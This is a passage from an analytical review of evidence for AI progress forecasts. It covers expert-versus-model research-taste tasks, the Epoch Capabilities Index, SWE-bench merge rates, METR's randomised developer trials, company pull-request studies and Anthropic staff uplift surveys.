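| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15 to 4.37) | 1.14 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75 to 3.70) | 1.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77 to 3.02) | 1.13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.29 (0.69 to 2.33) | 1.11 |
| Best human expert on each task | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16 to 0.54) | 0.70 |
| o1 | 0.07 (0.03 to 0.14) | 0.22 |

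A multiplier of 1.29 means that Opus 5 needs about 31 hours of computing where the experts need 40. The multiplier's interval runs from well below 1 to well above 1, so the safest reading is that Opus 5 was about as good as the experts, while Opus 5.5 was better than them. The intervals are wide because there are only eight tasks and a model's multiplier can differ by orders of magnitude between tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn are more confident in the trend than in the individual multipliers. The multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every 3.0 months since then (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0).

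Final scores have risen much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no clear sign of a speed-up. Both trends can be right because late improvements on these tasks take a lot of compute, so a small lead in score can be worth many hours. If compute for experiments will limit AI research, the multiplier is more relevant than the final score. It is weak evidence about whether AI will find things that people would have missed.

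Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the models' submissions. None contained a component that was new to the literature, and neither did any of the experts' submissions. Most people and most of the stronger models combined published methods. The experts and models differed more clearly in how they judged whether a result was real. The best experts first measured how much results varied by chance and then ignored any improvement smaller than that, whereas Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

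The tasks also suit AI because the Researcher gets a fast, reliable score for every attempt. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the score on four tasks, Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four tasks are too few to be sure of the drop, and the lower figure is unfair to the model because the experts still had their scores. The comparison is also biased against AI because an average attempt cost $282 for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for an expert, and models generally do better with larger budgets.

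In TasteVal, someone else has already chosen the problem. AI does less well on tests that involve judging proposals. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) had six models propose and rank 415 small experiments, and then had an agent attempt all of them. The models' top-ranked experiments matched the most valuable one more often than a random pick would, but Kanke could not show that they beat taking the experiment the model had written down first. Anthropic's test, *TASTE*, consists of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Human researchers agree with the reference answers about 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best model tested, agreed 60% of the time, where guessing would get 50%. One commenter on *TASTE* estimated that the human raters had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and doubted that this was enough for a considered opinion.

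Forecasters had set the growth rate of research taste by judgement. Jaffe and Sherburn put their measured rate into the AI Futures Project's model and kept Kokotajlo's other settings. The median date for superintelligence, AI far beyond the best humans, moved from mid-2030 to late 2028, mostly because the model then predicted faster progress after coding is automated. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that AI improves as fast at choosing problems as at designing experiments, and that a rate measured on single-chip tasks holds for research that uses many thousands of chips. The TASTE and rTaste results give reason to doubt the first assumption.

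### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

Most benchmarks are useful for a year or two. At first every model fails, and soon afterwards every good model passes, so models from 2023 and 2026 have rarely taken the same informative tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around this by estimating the ability of models and the difficulty of benchmarks together. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, assume that model $m$ scores on benchmark $b$

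$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ sets how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%.

Suppose two tests both have an $\alpha_b$ of 1, and the easy one has difficulty 0. Model A scores 73% on the easy test, which puts its capability at 1. Model B has taken only the hard test and scored 27%. A third model took both, scoring 88% on the easy test and 50% on the hard one. The 88% puts its capability at 2, and the 50% means the hard test's difficulty is also 2. B's 27% therefore puts its capability at 1, the same as A's, although A and B have no test in common. Ho and colleagues did this for 179 models and 38 benchmarks at once, choosing the values that best fitted 1,324 scores.

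Forecasters like the result because it gives them a long, fairly straight trend line. Epoch AI finds that the best models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, up from 6 before then. That month OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project assumed a gain of 15 points a year. The ranking also seems robust. *Messier* (2026) uses a separate collection of results and puts 74 models in a similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.84. A single model's score is less certain. The 90% interval for Claude Fable 5, the highest scorer in Epoch AI's September data, runs from 159 to 166, a range equal to nearly six months of progress.

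But a point on the ECI doesn't correspond to any amount of work. Epoch AI set the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 and GPT-5 150, so one point is a twentieth of the gap between those two models. In the discussion of *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Epoch AI's staff acknowledged that the index had no human baseline and no score that would mean AGI. A forecaster can therefore extrapolate the trend but has to guess what score AC needs. Starting from 161 points in August 2026 and adding 15 a year, a forecaster who guesses 180 gets late 2027, and one who guesses 200 gets the spring of 2029.

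One remedy is to convert the scores into another measure, such as METR's time horizon. Ho and colleagues found that capability scores predicted time horizons fairly well ($R^2 = 0.85$), but a converted score is subject to all the doubts about what a long horizon means. The conversion rate may also change over time. Jaffe and Sherburn found that a model's research-taste multiplier doubled with every 15.7 ECI points before December 2025, and with every 4.6 points since.

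A single score also doesn't show what each model is good at. Anthropic's Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall capability predicted, and worse on one that involves images. Coding matters more for estimating when AC will arrive, and Epoch AI now publishes separate versions of the index for software and mathematics. A bend in the line is also not enough to show that progress has sped up. In simulated data, Ho and colleagues usually detected a doubling of the pace within two or three months, but they also got a false alarm in 38% of the simulations where the pace had not changed.

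### From scores to useful work

SWE-bench Verified, part of Epoch AI's index, looks close to a programmer's job. It has 500 real problems from open-source software projects. A model gets a description of the problem and the code from before the fix, then writes a change, which counts as correct if it passes the project's tests.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) found that maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that pass SWE-bench's automatic tests. Four maintainers of three projects in the benchmark reviewed 296 such changes without knowing who or what had written them. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and would have accepted only 68% of them. METR divided the models' acceptance rates by this human rate, so a model accepted half as often as humans scores 50%. Even after this adjustment,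 acceptance was on average 24 percentage points lower than the automatic scores. Some of the rejected changes had poor style, but others broke code elsewhere or didn't fix the problem.

METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work. Each had one attempt, whereas a human programmer would get comments and revise. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. The result is a reason not to read a 60% score as 60% of the work done. Forecast dates depend more on whether the gap between scores and acceptance is growing. If acceptance always trails the score by the same amount, a forecast based on the scores is too early by a fixed delay, but if the gap widens, the error grows with the length of the forecast. METR estimated that acceptance was rising 9.6 points a year more slowly than the scores, but this is weak evidence because the difference was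 no longer significant when METR counted only the models that were the best of their time.

For *Remote Labor Index* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues gave AI agents real paid freelance projects and, without using automatic tests, counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025 the best agent managed 2.5%. By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. This shows that performance on whole projects can improve very fast too, which is evidence against the idea that AI is only getting better at well-defined exercises.

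If the rise follows an S-shaped curve and continues at the same average pace, agents will pass 90% around the end of summer 2027. This projection uses only two data points, and about half of the rise came with one model, since Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both score about 21% in Anthropic's table. Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier in TasteVal, so a model can beat experts at designing experiments and still fail most freelance projects. Even 90% would not show that AC had arrived, because a freelance project has a client's brief and an end, while a company's engineers maintain the same code for years. The index is more relevant to TED-AI, which has to be able to do nearly all remote jobs.

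### Saturation

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it reported that all its tests of AI research ability were close to saturation. Even newly published tests can be close to saturation. When *BlackBoxQuery (BBQ)-Bench*, a test of forming and checking hypotheses, was published, Gemini 3 Pro already scored 92.5% on it, and recent models outperformed the human baseline.

Near the top of a benchmark, large improvements in capability barely change the score. In the formula behind the ECI, the gain that takes one model from 50% to 72% takes a stronger one only from 95% to 98%. Faulty questions can easily hide a three-point difference. Epoch AI estimates that 5 to 10% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified are wrong, ambiguous or impossible. According to *Passing tests are not enough* (Baker, 2026), OpenAI argued in February 2026 that the benchmark no longer measures the abilities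 of the best models, partly because some tests are flawed and partly because models may have seen the answers in training.

Saturation hurts forecasters most as the milestones get close. Both AC and SAR lie beyond what the old tests can measure, so no data can correct the last part of any extrapolation. Saturation can also make progress look slower when AI research is accelerating, because the acceleration would appear first in the strongest models, whose scores would be flattening near the ceiling. New tests also take time to build. Jaffe and Sherburn spent about 30 hours on each task, before paying any experts.

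One response is to build tests without a practical ceiling. Jaffe and Sherburn use tasks where the best possible score is far above what the experts reached, and they compare the newest models with Opus 5 instead of with people. The scale can then extend past human level, but scores in that range only compare models with each other, which makes them hard to interpret, as with the ECI. Keeping test data secret helps prevent companies from training models on the answers. Artificial Analysis (2026), which publishes another composite index, uses some data that companies cannot see and plans to increase the share.

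METR has also looked for evidence outside tests. One of its studies separates human and AI contributions to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Another uses public records in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to check whether AI has made discoveries more frequent. Neither study relies on a measure with a maximum score, and both examine work that people wanted done. But discoveries can also become more frequent because more people are looking or have more compute, so forecasters have to remove those effects before crediting the rest to AI.

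## Experiments and field data on how much AI speeds up programmers

Randomised trials avoid this problem. If a coin flip decides which tasks programmers may do with AI, extra staff or faster computers help both groups of tasks equally, so any difference in working time comes from AI or from chance. In principle, such trials could replace Kokotajlo's personal estimate that AI had doubled coding speed by August 2026.

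Early trials used set tasks. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, timed 96 Google engineers on one complex task and estimated that AI cut the time by about 21%, with a wide confidence interval. An older trial of GitHub's Copilot found a 56% speedup, but the task was to write a very basic web server, and the AI's training data probably includes many of those.

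### METR's trial of early-2025 tools

METR ran a trial to measure programmers' ordinary work, described in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). In the trial, 16 developers completed 246 tasks using tools available from February to June 2025. All the developers contributed regularly to large open-source projects (software whose code is public), and they had worked on their project for an average of five years. A typical project was ten years old and had more than a million lines of code.

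Each developer listed real bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly assigned each task to allow or prohibit generative AI. Developers could use any AI tool, or none, on 136 tasks, and could not use generative AI on the other 110. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The tasks took two hours on average, and developers reported their own working time, including time spent on any changes a reviewer asked for.

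METR calculated the change in time as

$$S = \frac{\text{average time with AI allowed}}{\text{average time without AI}} - 1$$

and found that $S$ was +19%, with a confidence interval from +2% to +39%. The developers were slower with AI. Their uplift was 1/1.19, or 0.84x. The raw averages differed by 34%, but the tasks with AI happened to be slightly harder, and METR used the developers' forecasts to correct for that.

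The developers did not notice the slowdown. Beforehand they expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still thought it had cut their time by 20%. METR also asked economists and machine-learning experts for forecasts, and they expected cuts of 39% and 38% respectively. The developers predicted fairly well which tasks would take longest (the correlation between forecast and actual times was about 0.6), so they misjudged the effect of AI specifically. Surveys of staff at AI companies rely on the same kind of judgement.

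METR looked for the cause in 143 hours of screen recordings. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, but they had to write prompts, wait for the AI and check its output. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. METR found evidence for five of 21 possible explanations. Developers were too optimistic about AI, and the AI was unreliable. The projects were also large and complex, the developers already knew them very well, and the AI lacked knowledge that nobody had written down. The last three don't apply to a new program or an unfamiliar one, and Becker and colleagues warned against generalising to programmers elsewhere. The size of the slowdown was uncertain even for this group, because there were only 16 developers and the interval starts at 2%.

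### The follow-up, and developers who won't work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results in February. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), an uplift of 1.22x. The new developers took 4% less time (interval from 15% less to 9% more), an uplift of 1.04x. Both intervals include zero change. METR believes that developers had become faster with AI since early 2025, but calls the data very weak evidence of how much faster.

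METR thinks both estimates are probably too low, because the people and tasks that benefit most from AI were missing. More developers than before refused to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made refusing easier. Of those who took part, 30 to 50% said they had held back some tasks. One developer avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI but 20 by hand. Some also left tasks unfinished when they weren't allowed to use AI, and one finished none of those tasks.

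Suppose ten developers each have ten tasks, and each task would take ten hours without AI. For eight of the developers, AI cuts one task from ten hours to four and saves four hours across the other nine, so each developer's work takes 90 hours instead of 100. For the other two, AI cuts each developer's work from 100 hours to 40. Overall, AI reduces 1,000 hours to 800, a true uplift of 1.25x. Suppose the two developers who benefit most refuse to take part in a trial, and four of the remaining eight hold back the one task on which AI would save six hours. The trial then covers 760 hours of work, which AI reduces to 704, so it measures an uplift of only 1.08x. In Kokotajlo's formula, with a doubling time of five months, starting from 1.08x instead of 1.25x would make the predicted date of AC about eight months later.

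The bias also grows as AI improves, because more developers refuse to take part and the rest hold back more tasks. The measured uplift could stay at 1.08x for years while the true uplift rose. Repeating the same trial every year would therefore underestimate how fast uplift is growing, as well as how large it is.

This argument assumes that developers know which tasks AI speeds up, but the first trial showed that they can be badly wrong about AI's effect. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a reanalysis, suggests that they have some idea which tasks those are. AI saved 6% of the time overall, but 12% on tasks that developers had expected it to shorten substantially. That difference is modest, so the missing tasks would raise the average a lot only if they were quite unlike the submitted ones. Tasks that AI cuts from 20 hours to two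 would have that effect, if developers are right about those savings.

Refusing to work without AI doesn't prove that AI makes someone faster, either. Many developers in the first trial kept using Cursor although it had slowed them down, and some said AI made the work less effortful. Selection had also already begun in that trial. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant reports holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to do without AI. The first trial may therefore have exaggerated the slowdown. If so, some of the apparent improvement between the trials isn't real.

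Timing the work has also become harder, because some developers start an agent on one task and work on something else until it finishes. If a developer spends three hours supervising three agents, each task has taken three hours by the clock but only one hour of the developer's attention, and it isn't obvious which number to report. METR considers its timings unreliable for people who work this way.

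METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer models cause "material acceleration" but that this kind of trial can no longer measure it reliably. Each alternative METR is considering has a drawback. Higher pay and shorter trials might persuade more people to work without AI, but a short trial covers less of their normal work. Giving everyone the same set tasks would stop developers from choosing what to submit, but would make the trial artificial, as older trials were. METR could also assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing, but then even more of the keenest AI users would refuse to join, and the trial would be less able to detect an effect.

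### Records from companies and public code

Observational studies compare people's output before and after they start using AI. Because nobody has to give up AI, the samples can be much larger, but people choose when to start using it and how much.

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program's code, which colleagues usually review before merging it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times the earlier figure.

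That figure includes the effects of everything else that changed at the company. To isolate the effect of AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting it, then subtracted the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same over those months. This gave 1.46x at the level of use the company had reached by April 2026. Output rose only about 12% when a developer first adopted AI, and most of the gain came later, as the developer used it more. AI may not have caused all of that later gain, since developers who are more productive for other reasons also accumulate more AI-written code. Two stricter methods gave average effects since adoption of only 1.14x and 1.18x, neither significant at the 5% level. These methods may be too strict, because they can count gains from growing AI use as changes that would have happened over time anyway.

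The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that developers did not meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pull requests. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. The share of changes that developers later undid did not rise.

However, people were checking less of the code. The company's pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. A flat revert rate is good evidence that quality did not collapse, but weaker evidence that the code will be as easy to maintain, because developers only revert changes when somebody has noticed a problem.

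Adopting AI raised output by 44% in codebases created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, and the smaller gain could have been due to chance. This helps to explain METR's first result, since the projects in that trial were ten years old on average. The newer codebases also used more modern technology, so age may not fully explain the difference.

Microsoft's engineers got access to two command-line coding agents, Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI, around the start of 2026. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) used the output of colleagues who had neither tool to estimate how many pull requests early adopters would have merged without the agents. Adopters merged 24% more than this estimate (95% interval 14.5 to 33.7%), and the gain showed no clear sign of fading over four months. The engineers already had Copilot in their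 code editors, so the 24% is the gain from adding command-line agents to an older AI tool. If the older tool helped at all, the total gain from AI was larger.

Engineers also merged 50% more in weeks when they used the agents on five or more days than in weeks when they didn't use them. This is weaker evidence, because engineers may both merge more and use agents more in weeks when they have a lot of straightforward coding to do. All three authors work for Microsoft, which sells AI coding tools.

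Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from exactly a year earlier, because a developer from the same year who seemed not to use AI might have been using it privately. The table gives the combined effect of adopting autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work on their own.

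| What the researchers counted | Output after adopting AI, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3x |
| Files changed | 3.9x |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8x |
| Pull requests | 2.5x |
| Projects worked on | 1.5x |
| Releases of finished software | 1.3x |

Demirer and colleagues calculated the 2.8x figure for commits, an increase of 180%, by averaging each developer's percentage change, so the group's total commits did not necessarily rise that much. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another goes from 100 to 110, the average increase is 55%, but their combined output rises by only 11%. In the study, the effects were larger for less active developers but still substantial for busy ones.

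Demirer and colleagues also checked whether people were using the extra software. More new apps appeared in Apple's and Google's app stores and in the Chrome Web Store. But in all three, and on the download site SourceForge, total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise. Either the additional apps were poor or people hadn't found them yet, and the data don't show which. The study also leaves out software that companies write for their own use, which includes most of the code that matters for AI research.

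### Why time, code and products give different answers

Suppose an engineer works 40 hours a week, spending 16 on writing code and 24 on deciding what to build, reviewing and testing. AI makes the writing four times as fast. If the engineer still writes code for 16 hours, the amount of code quadruples, but no more of it gets reviewed and tested, so the company ships no more than before. If the engineer instead moves time from writing to the other tasks, work that used to take 40 hours takes 28, and output rises by 1.43x. A 4x speedup in writing code can therefore raise the amount of code by up to 4x and finished output by anywhere from 0% to 43%.

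Demirer and colleagues describe this with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with fresh effort. If AI multiplies the output of one stage by $A$, and the effort at the next stage stays the same, output there is multiplied by

$$\left[\theta A^{\rho} + (1-\theta)\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}$$

Here $\theta$ is how strongly the next stage depends on what it receives, and $\sigma$ is how easily more of that input can substitute for effort. Their results fit $\sigma = 0.25$, so $\rho = -3$. If $\theta = 0.5$, doubling the code multiplies the next stage's output by 1.21, and an infinite amount of code would multiply it by only 1.26. METR (2026) uses a related formula to convert an increase in code volume into a smaller overall uplift for a researcher.

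The bottleneck may not last. Engineers can move their time to the later stages, and AI can take over some of them, as it did with code review at the company with the doubling target. The calculation assumes that effort at those stages doesn't change, so a forecaster who extrapolates the 1.3x for releases assumes that little of this will happen. Releases are also a crude measure, since one can contain a single new feature or thirty. If developers put more into each release, the count will underestimate their gain.

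Counting lines of code can make AI seem to speed programmers up when it slows them down. When developers could use AI in METR's first trial, they wrote 47% more lines for each hour they had forecast a task would take, even though they took longer to finish. Counting pull requests is better, particularly if they aren't getting smaller, but it still doesn't measure what the code is worth.

Time saved on a task is also a poor measure of AI's value if nobody would have done the task without AI. A developer might use AI to build a chart in one hour that would once have taken ten. If the developer values the chart at only about an hour's work, it wasn't worth building before, and the tenfold speedup brings almost no gain. METR (2026) has since asked about speed and value separately in a survey.

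The right measure for a forecast like Kokotajlo's is how many human hours the same work takes with and without AI, across an engineer's whole job and at fixed quality. METR's trials come closest to that in design, but the selection problem has made their recent numbers too low to use directly. The pull-request studies' numbers are too high to use directly, because quality isn't fixed and developers can choose work that suits AI. If these studies' causal estimates are roughly right, an uplift between about 1.2x and 1.5x is plausible for ordinary software companies in early 2026. Data on shipped products matter more for the later question of how much automated coding would speed up AI progress. The 1.3x figure supports Kokotajlo and Lifland's expectation that most of a gain in coding speed would be lost to other bottlenecks.

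### From helping programmers to replacing them

These figures are already old. The data on output at the two companies end in April 2026, and the developers in the GitHub study had adopted their tools by the end of 2025. If time horizons double every four months, they have doubled twice since April. So an uplift of 1.5x in the spring is compatible with Kokotajlo's 2x in August but doesn't confirm it.

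None of the studies looked at a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI, where AC would matter most. Engineers there probably gain more than most programmers because much of their code is recent and they can use new models before the public can. But many of them spend part of their time waiting for experiments to run. Surveys and records from inside these companies cover these engineers but lack a comparison group.

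Even a perfect trial at an AI company would measure only uplift, which is an unreliable guide to whether the company could manage without its engineers. METR's first trial found that AI slowed developers down, but METR also had early evidence from several of the same projects that agents running Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a fix on their own. The agents tended to leave out tests and documentation or to break the project's style rules. The uplift result alone would not have shown how much of the job AI could already attempt.

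Demirer and colleagues count a stage of work as only partly automated if a person still has to review what the AI produces. The speed of human review then limits output, however fast the AI gets. Full automation removes that limit, so output could grow slowly for years and then jump when AI takes over the last stage that needs a person. A small rise in releases today is therefore weak evidence that AC is far away.

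At the company with the doubling target, 32% of pull requests had no human review, which is the closest these studies come to measuring work without people. But reviewers there had twice as many pull requests to handle as before, so the company may have skipped human review because it was short of reviewers, whether or not the AI was reliable enough to justify it. Developers also still decided what to ask the AI for.

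## Staff surveys and company records, and the dates drawn from them

Anthropic has surveyed its technical staff about how much its recent models help them, and the AI Futures Project uses the answers to estimate when an AC will arrive. These employees do the work that an AC would take over, but few of them still write code without AI, so they have to guess how long their work would take without it.

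### Anthropic's surveys

The AI Futures Project compares two of these surveys, taken about seven months apart. The median uplift was 1.25x in the first, and the geometric mean was 4x in the second. METR notes that the two surveys taken between them each had fewer than 20 respondents. wunan, a user of the forum LessWrong, summarises one of those two.

| Model | Respondents | Reported uplift |
|---|---|---|
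| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | Selected from the 30 heaviest users of Claude Code | Median 1.25x |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Fewer than 20 heavy users | Median 2x, mean over 3x |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Fewer than 20 staff, not only heavy users | Median 2x, mean 2.5x |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 130 staff from research teams | Median and geometric mean about 4x |

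Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives some details of the last survey, a poll from March 2026. Respondents compared their output using Mythos Preview with what they would have produced without AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic expects the true uplift was somewhat lower, partly because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question, but it still finds the overall claim plausible.

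The survey probably understates the growth because its respondents changed. Heavy users tend to report larger gains, so asking a wider group should have lowered the answers, but they rose. But a few unusual answers can easily shift the result of a survey of fewer than 20 people. The 1.25x figure is also close to the speedup that the developers in METR's first trial believed they were getting from AI when it was slowing them down.

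Ryan Greenblatt complained in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (April 2026) that nobody outside Anthropic could tell what the 4x meant. It might mean that employees would need four times as long to do their current tasks without AI, or that AI helps Anthropic as much as if everyone worked four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. Greenblatt thought the second very unlikely, and guessed that AI was equivalent to a 1.55x speedup across all work and 1.75x for research engineering. If the second meaning were correct, Greenblatt's median for AC would move from four years away to about 1.3 years.

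The two meanings differ because people change what they work on. In *My picture of the present in AI*, Greenblatt estimates that many tasks now take 3 to 10 times less human time, while others have sped up much less, and that people are shifting towards the tasks AI is good at. Suppose an engineer's 40-hour week used to include 20 hours of work that AI makes five times as fast and 20 hours that it doesn't speed up. With AI, the same work takes 24 hours, an uplift of 1.67x. The engineer then spends the other 16 hours on more of the tasks that AI speeds up, which would have taken 80 hours by hand. If asked how long the new week's work would have taken without AI, the engineer would correctly say 120 hours, or 3x the 40 hours worked. But the extra tasks weren't worth doing before, so the true gain is probably much closer to 1.67x than to 3x.

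Anthropic presumably meant to exclude such extra tasks by referring to projects that people would have worked on regardless. Respondents may still have counted them, since such a project can grow to include a dashboard or a test that nobody would have written by hand.

### METR's criticism and its own survey

METR reviewed a February 2026 report in which Anthropic used a staff survey to help argue that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. METR concluded that the survey was weak evidence because the sample was too small and the answer options were too coarse. It also objected to how Anthropic had framed the questions and to its counting one missing reply as negative, which matters in a sample this small. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on other evidence. It also criticised the report for overlooking that AI could greatly speed up research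 before fully automating it. The later Mythos poll had a much larger sample, but that doesn't make people better at judging their own uplift.

METR ran its own survey of 349 technical workers from February to April 2026, with separate questions about speed and value. For speed, the workers estimated how much longer their tasks would take without AI. For one of the three measures of value, they estimated how many months they would have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's. The median answer was 3x for speed and between 1.4x and 2x for the measures of value. If Anthropic's staff were thinking of speed, a similar gap would reduce their 4x to around 2x or 3x.

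The median respondent put the value of AI at 2x in March 2026, remembered it as 1.3x a year earlier, and expected it to be 2.5x a year later. The gain above 1x therefore doubled about every seven months in the first year, but respondents expected the next doubling to take about 20 months. If the remembered growth rate continued, the value would reach 20x in the summer of 2028. At the expected rate, it would get there five years later, in 2033. Neither date is a forecast of AC, because most respondents don't work at leading AI companies.

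METR's employees reported smaller gains in value than any other group. METR leans towards thinking that its staff lower their answers because they know how badly people overestimated AI in its first trial. They may also be overcorrecting, or their work may suit AI less. Among all respondents, seven claimed at least 10x on two or more measures of value. METR could check the public work of two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those who did may be unusually interested in AI. METR recommends that AI companies ask about value instead of speed, and prioritize surveying managers or productivity researchers over individual engineers.

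### Estimating time saved from transcripts

METR (2026) also tried to estimate uplift from records of people's work with AI. Amy Deng analysed 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven METR employees produced in January 2026. Deng used a language model to estimate, from a shortened version of each transcript, how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the parts that succeeded. Deng then divided this estimate by the time the employee spent, counting each ten-minute window in which the employee typed at least one message. The results for the seven employees ranged from about 1.5x to 13x.

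Deng treats these numbers as soft upper bounds on uplift. People use Claude Code where they expect it to help, and the transcripts leave out the rest of their day. Someone who spends four hours on tasks that AI makes four times as fast, and four in meetings, has an overall uplift of only 2.5x. Many of the tasks were also optional. One employee estimated times for eight pieces of work, and about 47% of that time was for work they wouldn't have done without AI. Deng compared the language model's estimates with only 34 human ones, and the model's were usually longer. Dropping windows without a typed message also leaves out time spent reading the agent's work, which makes the savings look larger.

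The employee with the 13x result ran more than two agents at once on average, while the others mostly ran one. Running several agents may be a real advantage that METR's trials missed because developers did one task at a time. The employee may also have been doing more low-value work. Epoch AI similarly used language models to estimate how much engineering effort went into the output of contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It also calls its result an upper bound, since engineers without AI would have built less or built something different.

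### What eight times as much code implies

Anthropic's code records don't depend on guesses about how people would work without AI. In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, up from a few percent before February 2025. That share is hard to convert into uplift, because an engineer may still spend hours explaining a task and checking the result. The amount of code per engineer is more useful. It stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, then rose to 2.5 times that level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. Anthropic warns that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

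In a note for METR that some colleagues dispute, Thomas Kwa argues that eight times the code still implies that Anthropic's researchers are more than twice as productive. Kwa starts with a standard economic formula in which a researcher's output depends on code and on everything else the researcher does. If AI helps only with code, the uplift is

$$U = M^{\beta}$$

where $M$ is the increase in code and $\beta$ is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa sets $\beta$ to one half, roughly the median of what people Kwa asked found reasonable. With $M = 8$, the uplift is $\sqrt{8}$, or 2.83x.

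This formula assumes a fixed level of ease with which extra code can make up for a lack of other work. Kwa therefore tried a more general formula, in which a number $\sigma$ measures how easily code and other work can replace each other. The simple formula is the case $\sigma = 1$.

| $\sigma$ | How much faster AI must make coding | Share of time spent coding now | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
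| 0.3 | 114x | 3.5% | 2.56x |
| 0.5 | 23x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
| 3 | 4.2x | 95% | 3.07x |

When $\sigma$ is low, extra code is of little use without more of everything else, so researchers move their time away from coding. To produce eight times the code in less time, they would need AI to make coding enormously faster, which frees a lot of time for other work. When $\sigma$ is high, researchers spend nearly all their time coding, so a fourfold speedup is enough to explain the eightfold increase in code. These two effects almost cancel when $M$ is near $e^2$, about 7.4, which is close to the 8 used here.

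The calculation also shows that either later stages of work hold back Anthropic's researchers much less than they hold back other programmers, or much of the new code is worth less than the old code. Demirer and colleagues' results for ordinary programmers fit a value of 0.25 for a similar parameter. In Kwa's model, that value would require AI to make coding about 270 times as fast, with researchers spending less than 2% of their time on it.

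Kwa's conclusion depends much more on the value of the new code than on $\sigma$. If AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, Kwa's estimate of the uplift falls to between 2.3x and 2.7x. AI may also use more lines to do the same thing. In METR's first trial, developers with AI wrote about 1.8 times as many lines per task, though the estimate was very uncertain. Correcting for this too lowers Kwa's estimate to between 1.8x and 2.1x. Kwa doubts that wordier code explains most of the recent growth in output, because AI was already writing most of the code when output was 2.5 times the old level.

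Nate Rush, Kwa's colleague at METR, finds an uplift of 2x plausible but thinks Kwa relies too heavily on one metric. If AI code is 1.5 times as long as it needs to be and half of what remains has very little value, Anthropic is producing only about 2.7 times as much useful code. Kwa's simple formula then gives an uplift of 1.6x, close to Greenblatt's guess.

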